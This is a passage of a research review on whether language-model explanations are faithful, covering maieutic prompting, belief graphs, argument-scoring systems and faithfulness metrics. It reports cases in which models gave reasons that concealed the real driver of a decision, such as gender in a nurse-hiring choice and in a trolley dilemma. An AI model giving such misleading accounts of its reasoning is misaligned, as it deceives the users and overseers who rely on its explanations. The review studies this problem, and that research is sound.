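A long chain of reasoning can fail even when each step looks right on its own, so checking the steps separately would miss the fault. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on games where a player works out the best reply to an opponent, then the best reply to that reply, and so on to a set depth. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, its individual replies were usually right, but it took the wrong number of steps. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes models that applied each rule plausibly but did not carry an intermediate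 conclusion forward to the later rules that depended on it.

In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), models did better when the prompt supplied the correct answers to intermediate steps than when it supplied only the intermediate questions. This suggests that the models could often identify the steps needed but did not reliably get them right.

### Maieutic prompting

Some methods deal with unreliable explanations by collecting many of them and looking for the verdict that fits them best. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) noticed that GPT-3 sometimes accepted both a statement and its negation, and sometimes rejected explanations it had just written. They named their version of this approach *Maieutic Prompting*, after Socrates' method of drawing out a person's beliefs and eliminating those that lead to contradictions.

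A small tree illustrates the method. The statement to judge, "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", and explanation B come from the paper. The rest of the tree and the numbers are invented.

1. Ask the model to explain both verdicts. For "true", it writes A: "Captain Kirk commands a ship in Star Wars." For "false", it writes B: "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek."
2. Test each explanation against its negation. The model accepts B and rejects "It is wrong to say that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek", so B passes and its branch stops there. But the model accepts both A and the negation of A, so A fails.
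3. Treat each failed explanation as a new statement and explain it both ways. In favour of A, the model writes A1: "There are many ships in Star Wars." Against A, it writes A2: "Captain Kirk's ship belongs to Star Trek." Both pass. If either had failed at the maximum depth, the method would have cut it from the tree.
4. Give every relation a weight.
5. Use a solver to find the assignment of "true" and "false" that satisfies the greatest total weight.

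Step 4 uses two formulas. The first measures how firmly the model accepts an explanation *E*:

*w*(*E*) = [P(true | *E*) − P(true | not *E*)] / [P(true | *E*) + P(true | not *E*)]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for B and 0.05 for its negation, the weight is 0.90.

The second formula measures how well *E* fits the verdict *A* that it was meant to explain, for a statement *Q*:

*w*(*E*, *Q*, *A*) = P(*E* | *Q*, *A*) / [P(*E* | *Q*, *A*) + P(*E* | *Q*, not *A*)]

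The weight is 0.90 if the model is nine times as likely to write B when told that the statement is false as when told that it is true. The weight is based on the same comparison as the Bayes version of the PEX score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the tree has these weights:

| Relation | Weight |
|---|---|
| B is true | 0.90 |
| A1 is true | 0.60 |
| A2 is true | 0.80 |
| If B is true, the statement is false | 0.90 |
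| If A is true, the statement is true | 0.70 |
| If A1 is true, A is true | 0.55 |
| If A2 is true, A is false | 0.80 |

These relations can't all hold, because A1 implies A and A2 implies that A is false. The solver loses the least weight by dropping the weak implication from A1 to A. This is reasonable, since the existence of ships in Star Wars doesn't mean that Kirk is on one. The solver then labels A1, A2 and B true and labels A and the original statement false, which satisfies 4.70 of the total weight of 5.25. The best assignment that makes the original statement true satisfies only 3.80. The verdict is therefore "false", even if the model would have answered "true" when asked directly.

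Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions. On Com2Sense, a commonsense test, accuracy was 58.1% when GPT-3 answered directly, 61.4% when it took a majority vote over many sampled explanations, and 72.5% with maieutic prompting. On CREAK, which tests facts about people and things, the figures were 60.3%, 70.5% and 85.2%. The second level of the tree accounted for much of the gain. With only one level, accuracy on Com2Sense was 61.3%, about the same as the majority vote, and a third level added nothing.

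In the main experiments, which produced these results, Jung and colleagues replaced the second formula with RoBERTa, a smaller model that checked every pair of statements for entailment or contradiction. With GPT-3's own link weights instead, accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6%, so about half of the 14.4-point gain over direct answers depended on RoBERTa.

### Belief graphs

A tree records which explanation came from which statement. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses a "belief graph" to store a wider set of relations. "Belief" here means only that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true.

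The REFLEX system turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would together entail it. It then prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises entail the statement. It repeats this process for the premises. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, a rule that exactly one statement in each pair should be true, and a rule that one option should be correct. The resulting graphs average more than 350 statements per question.

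In one example, the model answers that giraffes give live birth and, with higher confidence, that spiders do. The graph contains a rule that derives the spider statement from the premises that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. It also contains the negation, that spiders do not give live birth, which the model also labels as true. A solver looks for the set of changes that removes the contradictions with the smallest total penalty. Changing an answer or breaking a rule carries a larger penalty if the model was confident in it. Here the solver marks the statement that spiders give live birth as false, which is the right answer.

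Kassner and colleagues tested a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. To measure its consistency, they took all the rules whose premises the model accepted and calculated how often it also accepted the conclusion.

| Question set | Number of questions | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
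| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

The solver removed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the broken rules, which was its task. The answers hardly improved, with a net gain equivalent to about five correct answers in 1,623 questions. Kassner and colleagues present this as a success because the system gained a consistent explanation without losing accuracy. That is fair, but it also means that removing most of the contradictions did little to make the answers more reliable.

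The solver used the final graph to choose the answer, so the graph accurately shows how the whole system reached that answer, but not how the language model came to accept the individual statements.

### Verdicts computed from scored arguments

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula, rather than the model, then computes the verdict.

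The formula first combines the supporting arguments. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, their joint strength is:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

Two supporting arguments of strength 0.5 thus have a joint strength of 0.75. Combining the attacking arguments in the same way gives *R*. If the claim starts with a score of *b*, its final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *R*) when support is stronger, and *b* − *b*(*R* − *S*) when attack is stronger. A result above 0.5 means "true". If other arguments support or attack these arguments, the calculation starts with the lowest-level arguments and works up.

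One of the paper's examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model wrote a supporting argument with a score of 0.85 and an attacking one with a score of 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim would end at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper gives a final strength of 0.75, which the formula produces only if the claim started at about 0.71. In that case, the two arguments raised the score by only 0.04, and nearly all of the final strength came from the model's initial confidence in the claim.

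The accuracy results show the same dependence. Freedman and colleagues tested versions in which every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments mattered, and versions in which the model supplied the starting score. The table shows results for three of the models, with one argument on each side. Each set contains 500 claims, half of them true.

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
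|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 68% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim | Mixtral | 60% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim's starting score was neutral, verdicts calculated from the arguments were less accurate than direct answers in every row. Accuracy recovered when the calculation used the model's opinion of the claim as the starting score. That opinion contributes more to accuracy than any other part of the explanation, but it explains the least because no argument supports it.

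A second layer of arguments did not help either. With the model's own starting score, it raised accuracy in only 4 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 12. Maieutic prompting did gain from its second level, perhaps because it went deeper only where the model had contradicted itself. Writing and scoring arguments also takes a lot of computation. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), a version of the method used three times as much output text and nearly five times as much input text as direct questioning of the same model, gpt-oss-20b.

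Scoring arguments better can make verdicts more accurate. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained the model that scores the arguments, using the correct verdicts as feedback, and added "uncertain" as a third possible verdict. On 750 claims, the accuracy of the argument-based verdicts rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for the best system that answered directly. On a harder set of real-world claims, the best direct system was more accurate, at 48.5% against 47.1% for the best trained scorer.

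There is reason to be wary of the 67.7%, because the scorer that achieved it ranked arguments less well than the untrained scorer. The researchers measured the correlation between each scorer's ranking of arguments and the expected order from best to worst. It was 0.878 for the untrained scorer but only 0.709 for the most accurate one. Further training to rank arguments correctly raised the correlation to 0.921, but accuracy fell back to 58.4%. The most accurate scorer saw the claim together with each argument, so it may have learned to recognise true claims and score the arguments accordingly. The verdict would still follow exactly from the scores, as Freedman and colleagues promise, but the scores would no longer describe how good the arguments are.

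An explicit graph makes it easy to test whether a reason is necessary. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) delete one argument at a time from a discussion between several simulated experts and recompute the verdict. If the verdict changes, the argument was necessary. Unlike the follow-up probes for toxicity, this test does not depend on how the model interprets a question about additional reasons. However, it identifies the arguments that the formula for computing the verdict depends on, which may differ from those a careful reader would require.

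### Repairing an explanation with the fewest edits

New evidence can undermine an explanation that was consistent when the model wrote it. Suppose a moderator learns that the person who wrote the night-shift comment works the night shift and was joking about himself. This attacks the reason that the comment insults the workers, and may leave the verdict "toxic" without enough support.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *ARGUS*, treat such a situation as a repair problem. Their system represents a model's explanation as a network of arguments that attack one another, and a formal rule determines which arguments survive. If new evidence changes the status of a key argument, such as the verdict, ARGUS looks for the smallest change to the network that restores the desired status. In the example, it might add the argument that other readers could not have known about the joke, which attacks the new evidence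 and so reinstates the insult.

The difficulty of the search depends on the rule. Under the most cautious rule, called grounded semantics, a computer can decide whether a repair exists within a given limit on changes, in time that grows manageably with the network's size. Under more permissive rules, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xiao and Li therefore add an approximation restricted to nearby arguments.

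ARGUS was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and FEVER, a set of factual claims to check. It scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness than the strongest earlier argument-based system, and 14.5% higher on contestability, or how well people can challenge an explanation. These are relative gains, so a baseline faithfulness score of 0.70 would rise to about 0.77. ARGUS also needed fewer edits than the other systems that can repair explanations.

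Making few edits is sensible if most of the explanation is sound, because it avoids discarding good reasons along with the bad one. But the user has to choose which status to restore. If the user always chooses to keep the original verdict, the system will find the fewest edits that defend it, even when the new evidence should have changed it, which in a person would be rationalising.

### Whether enforced consistency removes errors

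Removing a contradiction can add errors, because the contradiction does not show which statement is wrong. Suppose a model accepts two contradictory statements, exactly one of which is true. A solver can restore consistency by rejecting either one. Rejecting the false statement leaves no errors, but rejecting the true one leaves two. If the solver chooses correctly with probability *q*, the expected number of errors is 2(1 − *q*), which is below the original count of one only if *q* is above 0.5.

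The result therefore depends on whether the weights favour true statements over false ones, and in REFLEX they sometimes favoured false ones. For a question about which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model at first correctly rejected river deltas. But it strongly accepted two false premises, that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. To agree with these premises, the solver changed the rejection of deltas to an acceptance, which was wrong.

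Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the solver failed to correct a false statement that the model had labeled true, either because the model's confidence in it was high or because the graph contained too little evidence against it. In another 30% or so, the graph lacked a rule needed for the right answer, and enforcing consistency can't supply what is missing. For example, when asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung because the graph didn't include the fact that people have a second one.

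Maieutic prompting improved accuracy much more than REFLEX did, so resolving contradictions can remove errors when the statements contain useful evidence. The comparison is inexact because GPT-3 started from near-chance accuracy and maieutic prompting also used a second model. Some wrong answers still had coherent explanations. When the method answered wrongly, human judges found that 42% of the explanations it had accepted were entirely factual. Jung and colleagues point out that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible.

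None of these systems can correct errors that cause no contradiction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models took a graduate economics exam, with a misleading detail added to some versions of the questions. Their accuracy fell, but their explanations remained coherent and their answers stayed stable when the researchers repeated the questions. A solver that looks for contradictions would find nothing to repair in such explanations.

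Someone with outside knowledge can correct these errors, and explicit graphs make the correction easier to apply. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5, the formula changed the verdict to "true". The user knew that the argument was fallacious, which comparing the model's own statements had not revealed. The formula also guarantees that raising the score of an argument in favour of a claim never weakens the claim, so a user can predict the direction of a correction.

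## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that move the decision

A model can give good reasons for a verdict it reached on other grounds. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was more qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man with high intelligence and a compassionate personality, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, which indicates that gender affected its choice.

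Follow-up probes might have missed this, because skills and experience are good reasons for hiring a nurse and GPT-3.5 would probably have stood by them. The swap revealed it by testing the model's decisions independently of its explanations. Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure. For each feature of a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores poorly if its explanations rarely cite the features that change its answers.

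### What faithfulness tests measure

Researchers have designed many tests of faithfulness that work by editing a text and watching the answer. Four are common:

- Insert words into the question. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention those words.
- Build a new question out of the reasons in the explanation. The explanation fails if the model answers differently.
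- Add a hint, such as a remark that the suggested answer is A. The reasoning fails if the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.
- Put a mistake into the model's written reasoning. The reasoning fails if the answer stays the same, because the model seems to have ignored it.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a model assesses a résumé, then edits it so that the model would make the opposite recommendation. The model assesses the edited résumé in a separate session. If the recommendation changes, the edit counts as a faithful explanation.

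In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, because they never examine the process that produced the answer. The parts of the network that produce the answer may not share parameters with those that produce the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

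Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, reveals a little more about the model's internal workings. It estimates how much each token of the question contributed to the answer by hiding random selections of tokens and recording how the answer's probability changes. It does the same for the explanation and then compares the two patterns of contributions. In the nursing example, the score would fall if "woman" contributed heavily to the choice but hardly at all to the explanation. But they class CC-SHAP as a consistency measure too, because similar patterns can come from different computations.

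### Whether a faithful explanation has to be consistent

Parcalabescu and Frank accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as Zhao and Daumé do in arguing for PEX. If an explanation correctly identifies what drove a decision, the model's other decisions and replies should agree with it. The tests are still valuable if this is right, because failing one would disprove faithfulness, even though passing one would not prove it.

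That inference assumes that the model works the same way each time, which is doubtful given the randomness in its replies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even removing a comma can change an answer. An explanation could accurately describe the first decision and conflict with the second because the model reached the second differently. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that a model might use the same parameters when it gives contradictory answers, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that consistency is necessary.

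The inference also assumes that the explanation is meant to be complete. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts omissions as misreporting. A few sentences will always omit part of a computation spread across a whole network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful was faithful by other metrics. Their argument is a fair defence of an explanation that omits a minor influence, but it's much weaker for the nursing example, where the omitted factor reversed the choice and a reader would take the cited factors to be the important ones.

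A harder case is a model that decides for good reasons but reports them clumsily. Suppose a model flags the night-shift comment because it insults the workers' intelligence, but writes only "The comment is disrespectful." When shown this reason in a fresh conversation, the model replies that another reason is needed, since many disrespectful comments are harmless. The explanation failed the probe because it was incomplete, even though it was true.

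It makes more sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree than to say that such a vague sentence was never faithful because it doesn't accurately represent the model's reasoning. Saying that would preserve the principle, but if every explanation that fails a probe counts as too imprecise to be faithful, then consistency is necessary only by definition, and we learn nothing more from the probe. "The comment is disrespectful" is closer to the model's actual grounds than "The comment has two sentences", though both would fail. If the clumsy model had written that the comment threatens the workers, the explanation would be plainly unfaithful, however good the decision.

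Consistency is therefore necessary only if the explanation claims to be complete and is precise enough to test, and the model applies one standard throughout. Mothilal and colleagues asked for jointly sufficient reasons in their toxicity prompts, which meets the first condition fairly well. Explanations usually don't meet it when the user hasn't asked for a complete one.

All four combinations of consistency and faithfulness are possible:

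| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A model flags a comment because of an insult, cites the insult and upholds that reason when asked again. | A model prefers a nurse because she is a woman, cites her skills and upholds that reason when asked again. |
| Inconsistent | A model flags a comment because of an insult, reports only that it is "disrespectful", then rejects that reason as too weak. | GPT-5.2 justifies a choice by a principle of not taking active measures, then takes one when the victims' genders are swapped. |

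Only the last example is a real case, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would not take active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so the change could be due to chance, but gender probably counted for more than the stated principle.

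### Changing one factor, or keeping only one

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the bank BNY, is the largest recent comparison of cited factors with actual decisions. It used two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In one, a model read a client's profile with 18 features, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk, from 1 to 5, of a prompt that combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. With each decision, the model reported the three factors that had influenced it most, in order.

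A factor is behaviourally necessary if changing it changes the decision, and behaviourally sufficient if keeping it while removing other information preserves the decision. Unlike the sufficiency of reasons in an argument, neither property depends on anyone's view of what a good justification requires. For a factor *f*, an original input *x* and an original decision *y*, the two scores are:

PN(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*M*(*x* with *f* changed) ≠ *y*]

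PS(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*M*(*x* with only *f* kept) = *y*]

*M* is the model's decision on the altered input, and *n* is the number of valid replies in three trials. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model picks a different advisor in two of three trials when the client's age is changed, and picks the original advisor in one of three when only the age is kept. Then PN is 0.67 and PS is 0.33.

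Pawar and colleagues changed a feature of a client by replacing it with the most different valid value, so the youngest age range became the oldest. They kept only one feature by marking the other 17 as unknown, but left the list of advisors in place. For the risky prompts, they deleted either the passage in question or all the other risky passages.

The study counts GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four of its eight models. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives averages over all eight.

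| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of cited order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of cited order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order gives an average rank correlation of 0, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect order of three gives 0.5, so an average of 0.35 is only somewhat better than chance. The individual averages ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both on prompt risk. Counting GPT-5.4 once instead of four times would lower the sufficiency figure for advisors to about 0.30 and barely change the others.

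The test itself accounts for part of this poor agreement. The models were told to consider both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different (necessity) and whether that factor alone would determine it (sufficiency), but they gave a single ranking. Necessity and sufficiency scores often order the same factors differently. For advisor choice, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no ranking could have matched both well.

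The 58% figure also needs care, because it compares the strongest of 15 uncited features with the weakest of three cited ones. A model could choose well and still do badly on that comparison. Pawar and colleagues therefore also compared whole sets, and found an average necessity of 0.584 for the three cited features and 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones. The cited features were thus about as influential as the best of those left out, which is a respectable result but falls short of identifying "the three most influential factors".

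The models did much better over the whole set of clients. The features they cited most often were also the ones that mattered most on average, with a rank correlation of 0.903 for necessity. A model could achieve that by citing age, goals and assets for nearly everyone, because these usually matter to financial advisors. Its explanations would then fit its decisions well on average but poorly for particular clients, which is the pattern in the results. In the prompt task, a similar habit may have made the explanations less accurate even on average. The models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a model's safety rules) most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score.

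### More reasoning, fewer omissions

GPT-5.4 left out fewer strong factors as its reasoning effort increased, but the order of the factors it cited did not improve as steadily.

| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor choice: omits a factor with higher sufficiency | 76% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Prompt risk: omits a factor with higher sufficiency | 25% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
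| Advisor choice: rank correlation with necessity | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.353 |
| Advisor choice: rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.498 |

Omissions fell by almost half with more reasoning, but the four settings cited largely the same features for the same clients, with an average overlap of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from changes in GPT-5.4's decisions rather than in its explanations. With more reasoning, the model may have relied more on the features it was already citing. That would still be welcome to people who use the explanations, but it wouldn't mean that the model had become better at reporting its own decisions.

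The necessity scores have no baseline for ordinary instability in the model's risk scores. In a side experiment with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another expression of the same risk, which should hardly affect the risk score. It still changed in about 31% of trials, whichever of the three cited factors they replaced. Any change counts, even from 4 to 5. In the main experiment, deleting the third cited passage changed the score in only 22% of trials, so a low necessity score is hard to distinguish from sensitivity to wording.

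All the profiles and prompts were synthetic, and BNY has not released them because they come from proprietary schemas and include harmful content. The models had to choose factors from a fixed list. With these fixed names, 24% of the positions in their advisor explanations changed when a query was repeated. When the models could use their own words, 93% changed, partly because paraphrases counted as changes. The list makes the experiment possible, but it also shows the model which factors exist and rules out an honest answer such as "this advisor came first in the list". Free-text explanations could be better or worse than those chosen from the list.

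### Sufficient compared with what?

No real client has a profile with 17 unknown features. If a model recommends a different advisor for such a profile, the remaining feature may not be enough to determine the recommendation, or the model may be reacting oddly to the missing information. The researchers could instead have kept the client's age and filled in the other features from real clients, which might have produced quite a different score.

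Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, show that this problem is unavoidable. For them, an explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Testing this means looking at other inputs that could have had the same explanation. With *x* for the original input, *e* for the explanation, *y* for an output and *x*′ for an alternative input, the condition can be written as:

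P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*′) P(*x*′ | *e*)

The left side is the probability that the model gives output *y* for the original input. The right side is the average of that probability over the alternatives, weighted by how likely each one is given the explanation.

Suppose a model calls the original comment toxic with a probability of 0.97 and the explanation is "It insults the workers' intelligence". If the other comments that fit this explanation are all insults from strangers, their average probability might also be 0.97, and the explanation is sufficient. If half of them are jokes that night-shift workers make about themselves, the average might fall to 0.60, and the same explanation is insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever a model's output varies among inputs that share an explanation, that explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient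 for another. Only an explanation that fully determines the output avoids this problem.

Somebody therefore has to choose the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues leave the choice to the model under test, in four steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It explains the answer.
3. It reads the explanation and writes alternative inputs that would fit it.
4. It answers each alternative, and the researchers compare these outputs with the original one.

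A test of self-consistent sufficiency has the model interpret its own explanation. This favours the model, which never has to deal with someone else's idea of a similar case, but the explanations were still generally insufficient. The scores agreed with older tests that plant a specific bias, where those tests applied, and correlated only weakly with a model's size, accuracy or uncertainty. The model's internal activations predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest, which might help developers detect the bad ones.

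A low score may mean either that the explanation leaves out something important or that the model is poor at inventing inputs that fit it. A high score doesn't prove that the explanation is good, because one that merely restates the verdict could pass this test, just as it could raise a PEX score.

The finding about size conflicts with other results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so as to change their own prediction, and found that success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Most of the edits were small, so the models weren't succeeding simply by rewriting the whole input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had earlier found that models tended to change the prediction with needlessly large edits, and that their smaller edits often failed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*,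 explanations improved with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Finding an edit that changes a decision and writing a sufficient explanation may be different skills, and it may be that only the first improves reliably with size.

### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

An explanation may be incomplete and still tell readers something about how the model will behave next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this directly. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to guess how the first model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

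NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much a model's explanations improve predictions of its decisions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, both cases were real records, and they differed in at most two features. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations made its decisions easier to predict.

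A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that explanations carry information specific to the model that wrote them, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are only plausible stories. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them.

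The predictors in that experiment were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, with follow-ups that altered the question in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a supporting fact. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 0.31 on average for a weaker language-model judge and by about 0.15 for a stronger one. For 28 volunteers predicting GPT-4's answers, it rose from 0.614 to 0.634.

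With the explanations, the volunteers made about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. The judges gained more, but that may be partly because they could decline to guess, while the volunteers always had to answer. The weaker judge scored only 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw the explanations, which suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, an explanation that merely encouraged it to guess would have raised its score. Either judge is also a poor substitute for a person, since the judge and the volunteers agreed on only about 60% of predictions.

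The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. They always made their first prediction without the explanation and their second with it, so some of the increase may come from having a second look. Their written comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a fact that applies directly to the follow-up question. For example, a volunteer who read that some American pupils get free lunches under a national programme could use that fact to answer a follow-up about who is guaranteed lunch. Another read that postal work is less dangerous than certain other jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. That explanation was persuasive but irrelevant to what the model did next, and in such cases volunteers sometimes abandoned a correct guess.

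Hong and Roth don't claim that a helpful explanation is faithful. A model that decides by habit could describe its habits well in an explanation, and readers would then predict its answers correctly without learning how it reached any particular one. That may be enough for somebody who only needs to know what the model will do.

### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings the others

If the tests measured a single property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. They have a model write several chains of reasoning for each question, score the chains with one metric, and train the model on either the best chain alone or the contrast between the best and the worst.

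The experiment covered three small models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B), two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics. Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The fifth is CC-SHAP. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) proposed the sixth, a "parametric" metric that changes the model itself. Researchers train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. If it does, the step presumably contributed to the original answer.

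Among the four tampering metrics, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Random changes would give about 36, so the metrics have something in common, but not much. One pair conflicted, with training on the added-mistake metric worsening the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This is probably because a model does well on the first by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, and on the second by keeping its answer when only the wording does. A model that becomes sensitive to every alteration therefore improves on the first and gets worse on the second.

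Training on the parametric metric carried over better, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 cases, while training on a tampering metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48. Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric metric as the more dependable target. However, in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models forget irrelevant knowledge or scrambled words, and the models still scored substantially on parametric faithfulness. Some answers must therefore change because forgetting damages the model, regardless of what the reasoning step contained.

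Sun and colleagues found that most of the gains shared by several tampering metrics came from cases where the reasoning changed to agree with the answer. For example, one question asked for a good strategy to improve health and supplied the fact that rest is good for health. Before the successful training, Qwen2.5-7B chose "a spa trip" while arguing that a spa trip might not improve health. Afterwards it gave the same answer and cited the fact about rest. This improves consistency, as expected from Parcalabescu and Frank's argument, but the model may have chosen the spa trip in the same way both times.

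## What an inconsistency shows about the model's reasoning

Passing a consistency test doesn't show how a model reached its verdict. Failing one is also hard to interpret, although researchers often take a failure as evidence of brittle reasoning, meaning reasoning whose results change when a question varies in ways that should not matter. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model gave two answers that cannot both be right.
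2. Each answer responded to the question that the researcher meant to ask.
3. The answers would usually conflict again if the researcher repeated the prompts.
4. Nothing that changed between the prompts was a good reason to change the answer.
5. Therefore, the model's answers depend on things that should not matter, so its reasoning is brittle.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but most experiments establish only some of them. For example, Llama-8B's answers conflicted when it accepted one reason for "toxic" as sufficient but not the full list, and the additional reasons gave no grounds for rejecting the list. This supports premises 1 and 4. But Mothilal and colleagues collected one reply to each prompt and never reversed the question, so premises 2 and 3 remain open.

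Each premise can fail for a different cause, and each cause has a control that would expose it:

| Rival cause | Premise it threatens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the probe | 2 | Include probes with an obvious answer, such as whether "it is written in English" is enough to make a comment toxic |
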